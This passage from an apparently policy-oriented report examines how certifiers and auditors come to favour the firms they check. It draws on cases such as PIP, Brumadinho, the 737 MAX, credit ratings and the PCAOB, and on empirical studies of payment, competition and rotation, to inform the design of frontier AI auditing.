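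In February 2021 the appeal court in Aix-en-Provence upheld two other judgments against TÜV Rheinland. The court accepted claims from 13,456 women and rejected those of 6,205 whose documents did not show that they had the certified model, according to its *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021). The award was €3,000 each, according to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021). A few months later the Paris appeal court also found the company liable, but only for the period from September 2006 to April 2010, the medical newspaper Le Quotidien du Médecin reported.

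The Cour de cassation settled the question of fault in May 2023, when it upheld the finding that TÜV Rheinland had failed in its duties of "control, prudence and vigilance". It struck down most of the rest of the Aix judgment because the appeal court had made the company pay for implants going back to April 2001, before the fraud began and more than three years before the audit that should have uncovered it. The Lyon appeal court now has to decide who is compensated and how much, and its rulings can also be appealed. Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025), in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, cite two 2024 decisions confirming that a certifier can be liable if it should have made unannounced inspections and did not.

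The courts found TÜV Rheinland negligent, but they did not find that it favoured its client or that any auditor noticed the missing gel and kept quiet. The record therefore points to a sophisticated deception, a narrow job description and careless checking more than to auditor capture. It also shows how much a client gains by controlling access. An auditor paid from a common pool would have missed the same fraud if it had also arranged its visits in advance and skipped the same comparison.

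### RINA and the Ali Enterprises factory

On 11 September 2012, a fire at the Ali Enterprises garment factory in Karachi killed more than 250 workers. Three weeks earlier, the Italian company RINA had certified the factory under SA8000, an international standard for working conditions. *Italy-based firm under fire for Karachi factory disaster* (Zaheer, 2012) says the certificate follows an audit of a company's policies, procedures and documents and is meant to ensure a safe workplace. Factories seeking certification usually hire and pay the certifier themselves, but it is unclear who paid RINA for this audit.

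Survivors and labour groups filed their best-known complaint against RINA with the Italian National Contact Point, a government office rather than a court, which hears complaints under the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies. The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *NGO coalition files OECD complaint with Italian NCP against auditor RINA* (2018) reports that they accused both RINA and its subcontractor of failing to detect safety and labour abuses. According to the OECD, they said that before certifying the factory, RINA should have found the faults that allegedly contributed to the fire. RINA denied breaching the guidelines and said it had followed the accreditation rules and standards.

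The contact point could mediate but not impose damages. After two meetings in 2019, the complainants signed a settlement, but RINA refused to. Clean Clothes Campaign's *Faulty Pakistan factory audit*, written by one of the complainants, says the agreement would have led to payments to the families and obliged RINA to improve its audits. In December 2020 the contact point recommended that RINA make a "humanitarian gesture" without accepting liability, and that it examine risks more thoroughly in dangerous industries and countries. According to an open letter from the campaigners, published by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, the money the families did get came from the German clothing chain KiK, whose goods the factory made and which paid under pressure.

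Whatever started the fire, the certificate of decent working conditions did little to protect the people inside, but this does not explain why RINA issued it. The inspectors may have been lenient, badly trained or deceived, or they may have done everything the standard required and found the paperwork in order. If RINA's account is right, the main fault lay in the standard and in how certifiers were expected to check compliance. The mediator's report might help to decide between these explanations, but RINA would not agree to its publication, according to Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Italy* (2020), which reproduces part of the final statement.

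In Karachi, the certifier kept its fee, whoever paid it, and no ruling made it pay for the consequences. Clothing brands tried another approach in Bangladesh, where they began funding a joint inspection body, the Accord, in 2013.

### TÜV SÜD and the Brumadinho dam

TÜV SÜD and TÜV Rheinland are separate companies that both grew out of German associations that inspected steam boilers. The mining company Vale hired TÜV SÜD's Brazilian subsidiary to assess a dam near Brumadinho that held back mining waste. The subsidiary declared the dam stable in September 2018. The dam collapsed on 25 January 2019 and killed 272 people, counting two unborn babies.

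Engineers judge such a dam partly by its factor of safety, roughly its strength divided by the forces that could make it slide. A factor of 1 means the dam is about to fail, so rules and good practice require a margin above that. The most serious allegation against TÜV SÜD is that its engineers knew the dam fell short of the required margin. According to a profile of the case by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, which tracks complaints against companies, they then used new and faulty calculation methods to declare the dam safe instead of refusing to sign.

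If that account is correct, this is closer to auditor capture than the PIP case. An engineer who gets a factor of 1.1 when the rules require 1.3 can report a failure or look for a method that gives a higher number. Looking for another method serves the client, and a reader who sees only the final certificate cannot detect it. But engineers sometimes have good technical reasons to change a method, and a court will have to decide whether these engineers did.

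TÜV SÜD has expressed regret and denies liability. Engineering News' *Germany's TÜV Süd 'shirking responsibility' over 2019 Brazil dam burst, court hears* quotes one of the company's lawyers telling a Munich court that the operator is responsible for a dam's stability. The company's lawyers also noted that Vale had agreed to pay about €6 billion in damages. Vale owned the dam and could have acted on its own knowledge of the risks, but that is a weak excuse for the certifier, because a stability declaration has no purpose if everyone is supposed to rely on the operator.

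No court has yet decided whether TÜV SÜD is liable for the Brumadinho dam collapse. About 1,400 claimants are seeking some €600 million from the company in a Munich court, according to *Brumadinho case moves forward*, by their lawyers, Pogust Goodhead. Three days of hearings in May 2026 ended without a decision on liability. The firm's *Brumadinho dam collapse claim progresses following three days hearing in Munich* (2026) says that technical experts and witnesses will follow.

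The criminal cases are moving at a similar pace. According to ECCHR's *Criminal trial opens in Brazil against Vale and TÜV Süd employees* (2026), the Brazilian trial began on 23 February 2026. There are 17 defendants, 16 of them individuals, and hearings are expected to continue until 2027, according to Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Brazil* (2026). Prosecutors in Munich said in May 2026 that they hoped to finish their investigation by the end of the year or early 2027, about eight years after the collapse. Certifiers have only a modest reason to be strict if a penalty may come a decade later or not at all.

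### Boeing employees doing the regulator's work

Nobody outside Boeing and the government audited the 737 MAX. Congress requires the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to delegate some of the work of certifying aircraft to the manufacturers. Boeing employees known as authorised representatives check on the FAA's behalf whether the company's designs comply with the rules, while the company pays their salaries. They are more like the internal safety teams that AI companies have promised under the White House accord than like outside auditors, except that they are supposed to act for a regulator.

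Two of Boeing's new 737 Max aircraft crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019. Claims Journal's *Boeing, FAA Failures To Blame For 737 Max Crashes* (2020) gives the death tolls as 189 and 157. Attention soon turned to MCAS, software that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots, many of whom did not know it existed.

The House Transportation Committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) blames faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of transparency by its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA. The committee's Democratic majority wrote the report, so its conclusions do not have the standing of a court's findings.

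In a flight simulator, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and described the condition as "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots will react within four seconds. Plane and Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* lists the test result among the facts that Boeing concealed from the FAA, its customers and pilots. The House Transportation Committee called withholding the result inexcusable but accepted that no rule required Boeing to share it, Business Jet Traveler reported.

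According to the same magazine, one of the representatives raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016 but did not pass them on to the FAA, and the design did not change enough. AirInsight quotes the committee's conclusion that the arrangement creates "inherent conflicts of interest". A representative might fail to tell the FAA about a problem out of loyalty, out of fear for their career, or because they think engineering problems should be raised with the engineers.

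Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020) reports that FAA managers overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing". That looks like regulatory capture, since Boeing got the decisions it asked for against the experts' advice. But managers can have sound reasons to overrule experts, so a full case for capture would have to show that these decisions sacrificed safety. According to AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters*, the FAA responded that its processes had "consistently produced safe aircraft designs" and that it welcomed the scrutiny.

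The rules were also part of the problem. Peter DeFazio, who chaired the committee, said the aircraft "was compliant and not safe", Good Morning America reported. Even an honest, fully independent inspector might have passed it if they had checked it only against those rules.

### What can be learned from chosen failures

The cases differ more than their common reputation as scandals of bought certificates would suggest:

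| Certifier | Who chose and paid it | Explanation the record best supports | Has liability reached it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arthur Andersen | Enron | Auditor capture | Yes; the firm collapsed, although the Supreme Court overturned its conviction |
| TÜV Rheinland | PIP | Deception by the client and negligent checking | Yes, in French civil courts; damages remain in dispute |
| RINA | Unclear; usually the factory | Too little public evidence to choose | No |
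| TÜV SÜD | Vale | Possible capture, if the allegations hold up | Undecided |
| Boeing's authorised representatives | Boeing employed them for the FAA | Conflicted staff, concealment, weak oversight and incomplete rules | Not a separate firm |

Changing who pays would have helped with only some of these failures. An auditor that Enron could not dismiss or reward might have insisted on different accounts, and one that Vale had not hired might have refused to sign. Catching PIP's fraud called for surprise visits and a comparison of two figures. The standard behind RINA's certificate may have needed stricter checks, whoever paid for them. The FAA was already a public body when its managers sided with Boeing.

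These case histories don't give a failure rate, because people investigated these certifiers after something terrible had happened, while the files of certifiers whose clients never collapsed stay closed. To judge how much Andersen's "maximum" risk rating for Enron should have worried the partners, one would need to know how many other clients had the same rating and turned out to be sound. A certifier with one disaster among 100 certificates is far worse than one with one among 100,000, but their case histories could read exactly alike.

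The cases also cannot establish that payment by the client makes failure more likely. If clients paid nine in ten certifiers, about nine in ten failures would involve a client-paid certifier even if payment had no effect. To measure an effect, researchers have to compare certifiers under different payment arrangements, including all those that did nothing wrong.

The selection also leaves out certifiers' failures that did not lead to disaster. If an engineer approves a weak dam and it happens to hold, no court will review the calculation.

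## Statistical studies of payment, competition and leniency

American credit rating agencies used to charge investors for their ratings and now charge the borrowers they rate, so researchers can compare the same agencies under two payment arrangements. Ratings run from AAA, for a borrower extremely likely to repay, to D, for a borrower in default. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, note that the agencies switched to charging borrowers in the early 1970s, just as cheap photocopying made it easy for investors to share a rating that only one of them had bought. Under this arrangement, called issuer-pays, an agency publishes the rating for free and bills the company that issued the bond. In 2008 Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged companies up to 0.0425 per cent of the value of most issues, or about $212,000 on a $500 million bond.

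Issuer-pays became notorious in the 2008 financial crisis. Banks had packaged home loans into securities and paid the agencies to rate them, and many investors could only hold securities with high ratings. A company that issues ordinary bonds can't easily avoid an unwelcome rating, because S&P and Moody's rate nearly all American corporate bonds whether or not the company pays. But an agency couldn't rate a mortgage security without the bank's confidential data, so banks could hire whichever agency asked for the least credit enhancement, the cushion that absorbs losses before they reach the holders of the top-rated slice. Competition Policy International's *Looking at Credit Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens* quotes a complaint that the market "actually penalizes quality" in this way.

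Many of those ratings turned out to be far too generous. But poor forecasts of house prices could also have produced bad ratings, so the crisis alone can't show how much the payment model mattered.

### When the payer changes

*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) examines how charging issuers affected bond ratings in the 1970s. Moody's began to charge issuers in 1970 and S&P followed in July 1974, so for about four years both agencies rated the same bonds but only Moody's charged the issuers. Among bonds issued between 1971 and 1978, Moody's ratings were higher than S&P's before S&P switched, and the difference disappeared afterwards. Jiang and colleagues estimate that S&P's ratings rose by about a fifth of a category on average, which cut the interest on a bond by about 0.1 percentage points and saved the average issuer $51,000 a year in 1974. S&P's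 ratings rose only for bonds that probably brought in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating.

The main weakness of this comparison is that a higher rating may be more accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) reports that after agencies began charging issuers, their ratings predicted defaults more accurately and promptly relative to those of agencies that investors paid. A borrower that pays also shares confidential information, which would justify a higher rating if the news is good. Only some ratings rose, which fits a conflict of interest, but confidential information could also explain the pattern if it matters most for weaker borrowers. A comparison of AI auditors could have the same problem, because a developer may show more to an auditor it likes.

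Charging the people who rely on a verdict can introduce a different bias. Investors who already own a bond, for example, may prefer not to see it downgraded. In an experiment reported in *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018), participants who rated companies on behalf of investors tended to give ratings that suited the client's existing position, though less so when the company's investors were more sophisticated.

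Data on factory inspections come closer to separating the effect of who pays the auditor from the effect of who is in charge of the audit. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) uses records from one of the world's largest companies that audit whether factories follow the labour rules of the brands they supply. The records cover 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. The brands nearly always decided which factories would be audited, and whether the brand or the factory would pay. In comparisons of the same factory over time, auditors recorded 8 per cent fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid, an average of 5.9 instead of 6.5.

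This is a much smaller effect than in Gujarat, where false reports fell by about 80 per cent. One plausible reason is that the brands stayed in charge, so a factory that paid for a strict audit could not easily switch auditors. This would support Duflo and colleagues' suspicion that a central fund achieves little if the audited firm can still choose its auditor. The comparison is loose, though, because the factory study counts what auditors recorded, and nobody revisited the factories to see what they had missed. The brands might also have chosen factories that were already improving to pay for their own audits, although interviews suggested that they did not decide on that basis.

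### When a rival arrives

For decades, Moody's and S&P dominated the rating of American companies. Between 1997 and 2007, a third agency, Fitch, increased its share of bond ratings in the median industry from less than a tenth to about a third. Fitch grew faster in some industries than in others, and Becker and Milbourn used these differences to study how Moody's and S&P responded.

Using about 19,600 company ratings from 1995 to 2006, they found that S&P gave more generous ratings where Fitch had a larger market share. Where Fitch's share was 14 percentage points higher, S&P's ratings were higher by the equivalent of moving about one company in five up a step. The estimate fell to about one in nine, and became less certain, when they compared each company only with itself over time. S&P's ratings also predicted default less well where Fitch's share was larger. In one estimate, companies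 with low ("speculative") ratings were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those with high ("investment-grade") ratings when Fitch's share was small, but only 2.2 times as likely when it was large.

Becker and Milbourn doubt that sellers shopping for ratings can explain this, because S&P and Moody's rated almost every corporate bond anyway. They think it more likely that competition reduced the future profits that a good reputation protects, and so gave the agencies less reason to be careful.

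The study's weakness is that Fitch did not enter industries at random. Becker and Milbourn tested several other explanations, including that Fitch did well where defaults were hard to predict, but found that companies' accounts predicted default just as well in the industries where Fitch did well. However, Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, found no relation between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings once they controlled for unobserved differences between industries. It is therefore uncertain whether Fitch's growth inflated corporate ratings.

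Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed 28 million car emissions tests from 2007 to 2010 at 11,423 testing stations in New York State, most of them private garages. The state fixes the price of a test, but garages can earn much more from later repairs, and owners whose cars fail are 11 per cent less likely to return the following year. Each additional rival within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by about 0.07 percentage points. Since 7 per cent of cars fail, garages with one more rival nearby pass about one in every hundred cars that would otherwise fail.

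Other patterns in the data suggest that stations facing more competition were more lenient, and were not just testing cleaner cars. Stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles had no customers to lose, and they did not pass more cars when rivals were nearby. Competition also did not raise the pass rate of luxury cars, whose owners are less likely to shop around. New garages needed customers most, and their pass rates responded to competition several times as strongly as those of established garages.

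Competition also seems to do the most harm where tests are easy to cheat. A mechanic can erase the fault codes in a car's computer, but indicators then show that the computer has not finished rechecking the car. The rules allowed two incomplete indicators on cars from model years 1996 to 2000 but only one on newer cars, so cheating was harder on the newer cars. An extra rival raised the pass rate of the older cars by about 0.25 percentage points and had almost no effect on the newer ones. Newer cars also fail less often, which could explain part of the difference.

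Bennett and colleagues inferred leniency from pass rates and did not retest the cars. They also measured only the effect of an extra rival, which may be a small part of the problem. Earlier studies of tailpipe tests, which are easier to manipulate, estimated that inspectors fraudulently passed between 20 and 50 per cent of the cars that should have failed. New York also supervised its garages, carrying out nearly 7,000 open and undercover checks in 2010, after which it revoked 66 licences and suspended 109.

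Sweden's rules for its roadworthiness testing market were meant to weaken any incentive to break them. In *Competition Makes Inspectors More Lenient*, Habte and Holm (2022) studied 22.5 million tests conducted there from 2010 to 2015. Even so, they found that stations in highly competitive areas were more lenient. Stations might have opened where customers' cars were in better condition, so Habte and Holm used statistical methods intended to remove that kind of bias.

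### The next job

An individual tester may care more about a future employer than about the auditor's next contract. Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016), in *Revolving doors on Wall Street*, studied credit analysts who left rating agencies to work for companies they had rated. They found that the analysts' ratings of their future employers were inflated, relative to other agencies' ratings, before the analysts moved. Their ratings of other companies were not inflated, so the analysts were not just optimistic by nature. Some may have rated a company highly and wanted to work there because they sincerely admired it, but the ratings would have misled investors either way.

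The prospect of a better job can also make analysts work harder. Kempf (2019), in *The Job Rating Game*, linked the careers of 245 Moody's analysts to 24,406 ratings of complex securities issued between 2000 and 2009. Of the analysts, 27 per cent later joined a prestigious investment bank that arranged deals rated by Moody's, and 13 per cent joined one whose deals they had rated themselves. Kempf measured accuracy by how little a separate team at Moody's later revised an analyst's original ratings. Analysts who were more accurate than colleagues rating similar products at the same time were considerably more likely to be hired by the banks. Analysts also became more accurate when their chances of being hired rose.

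Kempf also found favouritism, in that a bank was more likely to hire an analyst who had been optimistic about its deal. General optimism did not improve an analyst's job prospects. ProMarket reports that analysts' accuracy on a future employer's securities began to deteriorate in their last year at Moody's. The two studies are compatible because analysts had reason to show skill to every possible employer most of the time, but may have become lenient towards one bank once a move there was close.

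Kempf suggests that barring analysts from joining companies they have recently rated would reduce their effort less than barring them from joining any bank. In frontier AI, the two rules would be almost the same, because a tester who had recently examined models from all six companies in the White House accord could not join any of them. Such a rule would remove much of the temptation to be lenient, but auditors might have to pay more to recruit people who would otherwise expect to move to a developer.

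### Familiarity and rotation

An auditor that returns to the same client every year may become too trusting, or may learn where to look. Short and colleagues found that audit teams recorded 4 per cent fewer violations when at least one member had audited the factory before. The researchers controlled for the number of previous audits, since factories tend to improve after repeated audits.

Audit teams with more training and experience recorded more violations. Each additional in-house course taken by a team's best-trained member added about 0.14 violations, so seven more courses would add about one, which is more than the 0.6 drop when the factory paid. Years of service also increased the count, but each additional year added less, and a graduate degree made no detectable difference. All-male teams recorded fewer violations than mixed or all-female teams. Unannounced audits found slightly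 more violations than announced ones, but the difference could have been chance. Surprise visits may still help against a client that hides evidence, as PIP did.

Financial regulators have argued about auditor rotation for decades. American rules limit the partner who leads a company's audit to five years, while the European Union also requires many companies to change audit firms, generally after ten. The US overseer of auditors, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, raised the idea of compulsory firm rotation in 2011. Most of the 684 letters it received were opposed, and in 2013 the House of Representatives passed a bill to forbid such a requirement.

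*A structured literature review of empirical research on mandatory auditor rotation* (Florio, 2024) covers 128 studies published between 2000 and 2022. Until 2015, favourable and unfavourable results for rotation were roughly balanced. Since then, slightly more have been favourable, but results still depend on the country, the research method and whether the whole firm or only the partner changes. Most of the studies look at audit quality, and few examine independence directly.

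Much of the research on long relationships may also have compared companies that were different to begin with. *Selection bias in audit firm tenure research* (Zhou, Weber and Wen, 2024) shows that companies that keep the same auditor for a long time already differ at the start from those that soon change. For example, a well-run company may give its auditor little trouble and see no reason to replace it, so a simple comparison would attribute the company's good accounts to the long relationship. When Zhou and colleagues followed the same pairs of clients and auditors over time, they found no evidence that quality rose or fell, though growing expertise and growing leniency could have cancelled each other out.

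Cheynel and Zhou (2024), in *Auditor Tenure and Misreporting*, built a mathematical model of how companies and auditors choose each other and estimated it from data. In their model, longer relationships reduce both costs and misstatements, and compulsory rotation disrupts those gains. This conclusion depends on how well the model describes companies' choices.

By contrast, *Mandatory audit partner rotation and earnings informativeness in the bond market* (Xiao and Qin, 2024) found that the bond market responded more strongly to companies' reported earnings in the years just after a compulsory change of audit partner. The effect came from companies with bad earnings. New partners may therefore make bad news more credible or bring more of it to light, but a market response can't show which.

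Publishing how long an auditor has served may improve audits without forcing any auditor to leave. *Audit regulation and auditors' behaviour* (2025) reports "some evidence" that audits improved after American rules required this disclosure, whether the auditor's tenure was long or short. Disclosure may make auditors more careful because they expect more scrutiny, even if, as Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore argued, it does little for readers.

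Supporters of rotation also argue that a departing auditor works harder in its last year because its successor will review the work. For this to help in AI, the successor would need access to the earlier tests and a reason to criticise them. If the developer picks the successor, it can choose one that is unlikely to criticise the earlier work.

Rotation also needs enough auditors to rotate between. McGregor and Malambe concluded in *Empirical evidence of the effect of mandatory audit firm rotation* that compulsory rotation in South Africa did not make the audit market less concentrated. If only two organisations could audit a frontier developer in depth, they would trade clients, and each might judge the other's past work leniently in the hope of the same treatment.

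The evidence on dependence is also mixed. Reynolds and Francis found that local audit offices were stricter with their relatively large clients, but *External Audit Quality* (2025), a literature review, finds that larger and more independent auditors are consistently associated with better audits. This could be partly because careful companies choose such auditors, much as stable companies keep the same auditor for longer.

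### Does competition make auditors stricter?

Researchers have measured some channels of capture much better than others:

| Channel | Clearest result | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Payment by the audited firm | 8 per cent fewer violations recorded in factory audits | Nobody rechecked the factories |
| Choice among rival auditors | About one in a hundred failing cars let through for each extra nearby garage | Leniency inferred from pass rates |
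| A future job with the client | Analysts inflated ratings of future employers | Covers only analysts who moved |
| A long relationship | 4 per cent fewer violations with a returning factory auditor; no change over time in financial audits | Learning may hide leniency |
| Dependence on a large client | No consistent harm in financial audits | Clients and auditors choose each other |

The effect of letting clients choose among rival inspectors is the best measured, because inspectors in two countries gave millions of comparable verdicts. There is less evidence on the effect of selling clients other services, although Short and colleagues cite work by Pierce and Toffel that found auditors more lenient where such sales were a lucrative opportunity. None of these studies measures how much a client gains by controlling access or influencing the standard. Both could matter more in AI than in car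 inspection, where every garage can plug into the same kind of computer and the state writes the test.

Competition does not always make verdicts more lenient. Becker and Milbourn cite a study by Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips, which found that ratings of insurance companies became more informative when S&P began to compete with A.M. Best, until then the only agency rating them. They also cite Hong and Kacperczyk's evidence that competition improved the work of equity analysts, who advise investors on shares. These investors pay for the advice indirectly and soon find out whether a short-term forecast was right. Many corporate bonds, by contrast, receive their first rating ten or twenty years before they fall due.

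Competition is therefore most likely to raise rigour if the customer wants an accurate verdict and can quickly tell who provides one. It is most likely to lower rigour if the customer wants a pass, the verdict is easy to skew and mistakes stay hidden for years. All three of those harmful conditions apply when a developer chooses the auditor that judges whether its safeguards are adequate.

Having only one auditor would not be a safe alternative. It could not lose clients to a rival, but it would also have little reason to improve, and an overseer could not compare its findings with anyone else's. Becker and Milbourn think reputation works best with a modest amount of competition, but their evidence comes from one industry and is not enough to determine how many AI auditors a regulator should license.

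Price rules can also encourage leniency. New York's garages could not attract customers by charging less, so a lenient test was one of the few ways they could compete. A verification pool that paid every auditor the same fee but let developers choose among them could give auditors the same incentive.

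## The record of inspection bodies funded by industry fees

Industries have paid for inspection through common funds for more than forty years, though none has run exactly the verification pool defined earlier. American nuclear utilities paid for a central body with its own inspectors, as did clothing brands that buy from Bangladesh. A levy on American companies funds a board that inspects their accountants, and drug makers pay fees to the government agency that reviews their products. The closest match to a pool with assignment was a proposed board that would have assigned credit rating agencies to the banks that needed ratings. The Senate approved it in 2010, but it was never created. These bodies offer some evidence about when a common fund comes to serve the firms that pay into it, which the theory left open.

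### Nuclear utilities inspecting each other

After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include experienced staff borrowed from other utilities, visit each plant about every two years and grade it from 1, the best, to 5. Membership is voluntary and members' dues fund INPO, but every US utility with a nuclear plant belongs to it, according to *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026).

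Utility executives sit on the board of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), so the firms it inspects control its budget. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* calls this an "unusual step" because the industry put itself in charge of INPO while giving it "ample authority to bring pressure for change" on its members.

In the earlier worked example, leniency was more profitable than honesty because the board tended to drop strict auditors. The example left out a reason that INPO's members have to want strictness, since an accident at one plant hurts all of them. The Three Mile Island accident halted nuclear development in the US. Under the Price-Anderson Act, the federal law on nuclear liability, every reactor owner must also contribute if the damage from an accident anywhere in the country exceeds the first layer of insurance. A chief executive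 who wanted a lenient INPO would therefore be accepting more risk from other companies' plants.

INPO announces its grades at a closed meeting of chief executives, where a poor grade is embarrassing. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) attributes INPO's success more to the chief executives' involvement and to harsh but private criticism by peers than to federal authority or penalties. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the utilities own, also takes the grades into account when it sets premiums. Devanney, a blogger and scathing critic of the NRC, argues that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

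Peer pressure within an industry has sometimes worked only with the regulator's help. The industry-funded Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but the plant did not change enough. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner's board that management was to blame, and the company's top executives left in 1988.

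The usual evidence that INPO works is that American reactors ran about 60 per cent of the time in the year after Three Mile Island and more than 90 per cent of the time by the late 2000s. That measures reliability, which is related to safety but not the same, and the NRC also tightened its rules in those years. The lack of another meltdown is weaker evidence than it looks, because about 100 reactors running for 45 years make only 4,500 reactor-years. If meltdowns happened on average once in that many reactor-years, there would be a 37 per cent chance of seeing none. There has also been at least one serious near miss. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost through the lid of the reactor vessel, and neither INPO nor the NRC had caught the damage in the years it was growing.

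INPO does not publish its grades or reports. A plausible argument for secrecy is that plant staff will admit more to fellow operators if they don't expect to read about it in the newspaper. But secrecy also means outsiders can't tell whether the grades have become more generous over time. The NRC can see INPO's evaluations. In 1990 two members of Congress asked GAO, which audits for Congress, to review the relationship between the NRC and INPO, and GAO reported on it in *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991).

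Membership in INPO is voluntary, and Camacho reports that several nuclear startups are balking at joining. If they build reactors outside INPO, the existing members will share the consequences of any accidents at those reactors but have no influence over how the startups run them.

### A compulsory levy and a board that politicians control

Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after Enron and other accounting scandals. Companies still choose and pay their own auditors, but the PCAOB itself inspects a sample of the finished audits.

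The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) gets its money from a compulsory levy on public companies, brokers and dealers, not from the accounting firms it inspects. The levy is $306 million for 2026, down from $375.9 million in 2025, according to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Slashes 2026 Budget, Board Member Salaries in Historic Move*. The SEC appoints the board's members and must approve its budget.

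PCAOB staff inspect firms with at least 100 public-company clients every year and smaller firms at least every three years. They mostly review audits that look risky, plus some chosen at random, and read the auditor's working papers to check whether it collected enough evidence for its opinion. The PCAOB publishes a report on each firm, but keeps its criticisms of the firm's quality controls secret if the firm fixes the problems within a year.

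Inspection works only if a firm doesn't know which audits the inspectors will pick. KPMG, one of the Big Four accounting firms, had done badly in inspections, and between 2015 and 2017 it obtained confidential lists of the KPMG audits that the PCAOB planned to examine. According to the SEC, some of the information came from former PCAOB staff whom KPMG had hired, and some from a PCAOB employee seeking a job at KPMG. KPMG partners used the lists to review the papers for those audits before the inspectors arrived. In 2019 KPMG paid $50 million to settle the SEC's charges, which also covered cheating on training exams. The source of the PCAOB's funding made no difference, because the inducement was a job, one of the hidden favours in Tirole's model.

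The inspectors' main measure is the share of inspected audits in which the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, report these rates for the six largest firms:

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
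| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

A deficient audit doesn't mean the company's accounts were wrong. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports*, which gives the profession's view, points out that only one of the 312 audits reviewed in 2025 led a company to correct its published accounts. That could mean the inspectors are too fussy about paperwork, but companies rarely correct accounts unless someone shows they are wrong, and a deficient audit is less likely to do so.

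The Big Four's 2025 inspection results look very good, perhaps suspiciously so. PCAOB inspectors found about 20 deficient audits out of 256, compared with 50 out of 255 the year before. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) puts the chance that random variation explains the fall at about 1 in 14,000. If the improvement since 2022 had continued at the same pace, the combined deficiency rate would have been about 17 per cent instead of 8.

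In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB, but the Senate removed that provision. The SEC then replaced all but one of the board's members and cut its budget. The new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, is a retired EY auditor, according to JD Supra's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*.

The timing of the reports adds to the suspicion. The PCAOB had dated all four of the previous year's reports on the same day, but this time the dates ran from 21 May to 22 July, with EY's report last. A firm can ask the PCAOB to change a draft report, and can then ask the SEC to review the final one. The CLS Blue Sky Blog post suggests that some firms may have persuaded the PCAOB or the SEC to remove findings, though it calls this speculation about a confidential process. It also quotes a law firm's advice that "there has never been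 a better time" to challenge the inspectors.

The audits may also have improved. Ho and Flook note that preliminary findings already pointed to an improvement in 2025, before Logothetis took office in February 2026. The smaller firms improved too, and EY attributes its improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. No public evidence shows that anyone softened a finding. A second team could settle the matter by reinspecting some of the same audits, but the law keeps the inspectors' papers confidential.

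The PCAOB also plans to change how it inspects. CFO Brew's *PCAOB chair charts new course for audit inspections* reports that Logothetis wants to concentrate on each firm's system of quality control and review individual audits mainly to check that system. Logothetis argues, fairly, that a handful of audits gives an incomplete picture of a firm. But a PCAOB speech, *Confidence in the Capital Markets*, warns that reviews of individual audits may have been "the biggest driver of improvements to audit quality". TÜV Rheinland approved PIP's quality system throughout the implant fraud, which is a good reason to keep examining the audits themselves.

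Two other changes would reduce outside scrutiny. The PCAOB has proposed dropping a requirement that the largest firms have an outside expert evaluate their quality controls, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*. Cohn (2026) reports in *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* that in August 2026 the PCAOB was preparing to close the office that represents investors.

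Umesh (2026) reports in *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027* that the board has approved a budget of $350 million for 2027, though the SEC must still agree to it. That would be about 12 per cent less than in 2025. In *Statement On PCAOB 2026 Budget*, the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, presented the first round of cuts as a step towards "refocusing the PCAOB on its core mission". A smaller budget doesn't prove that the PCAOB has been captured, but the episode shows that a compulsory levy protects an inspector only from the firms that pay it, and not from whoever appoints its board and sets the size of the levy.

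### Clothing brands and unions in Bangladesh

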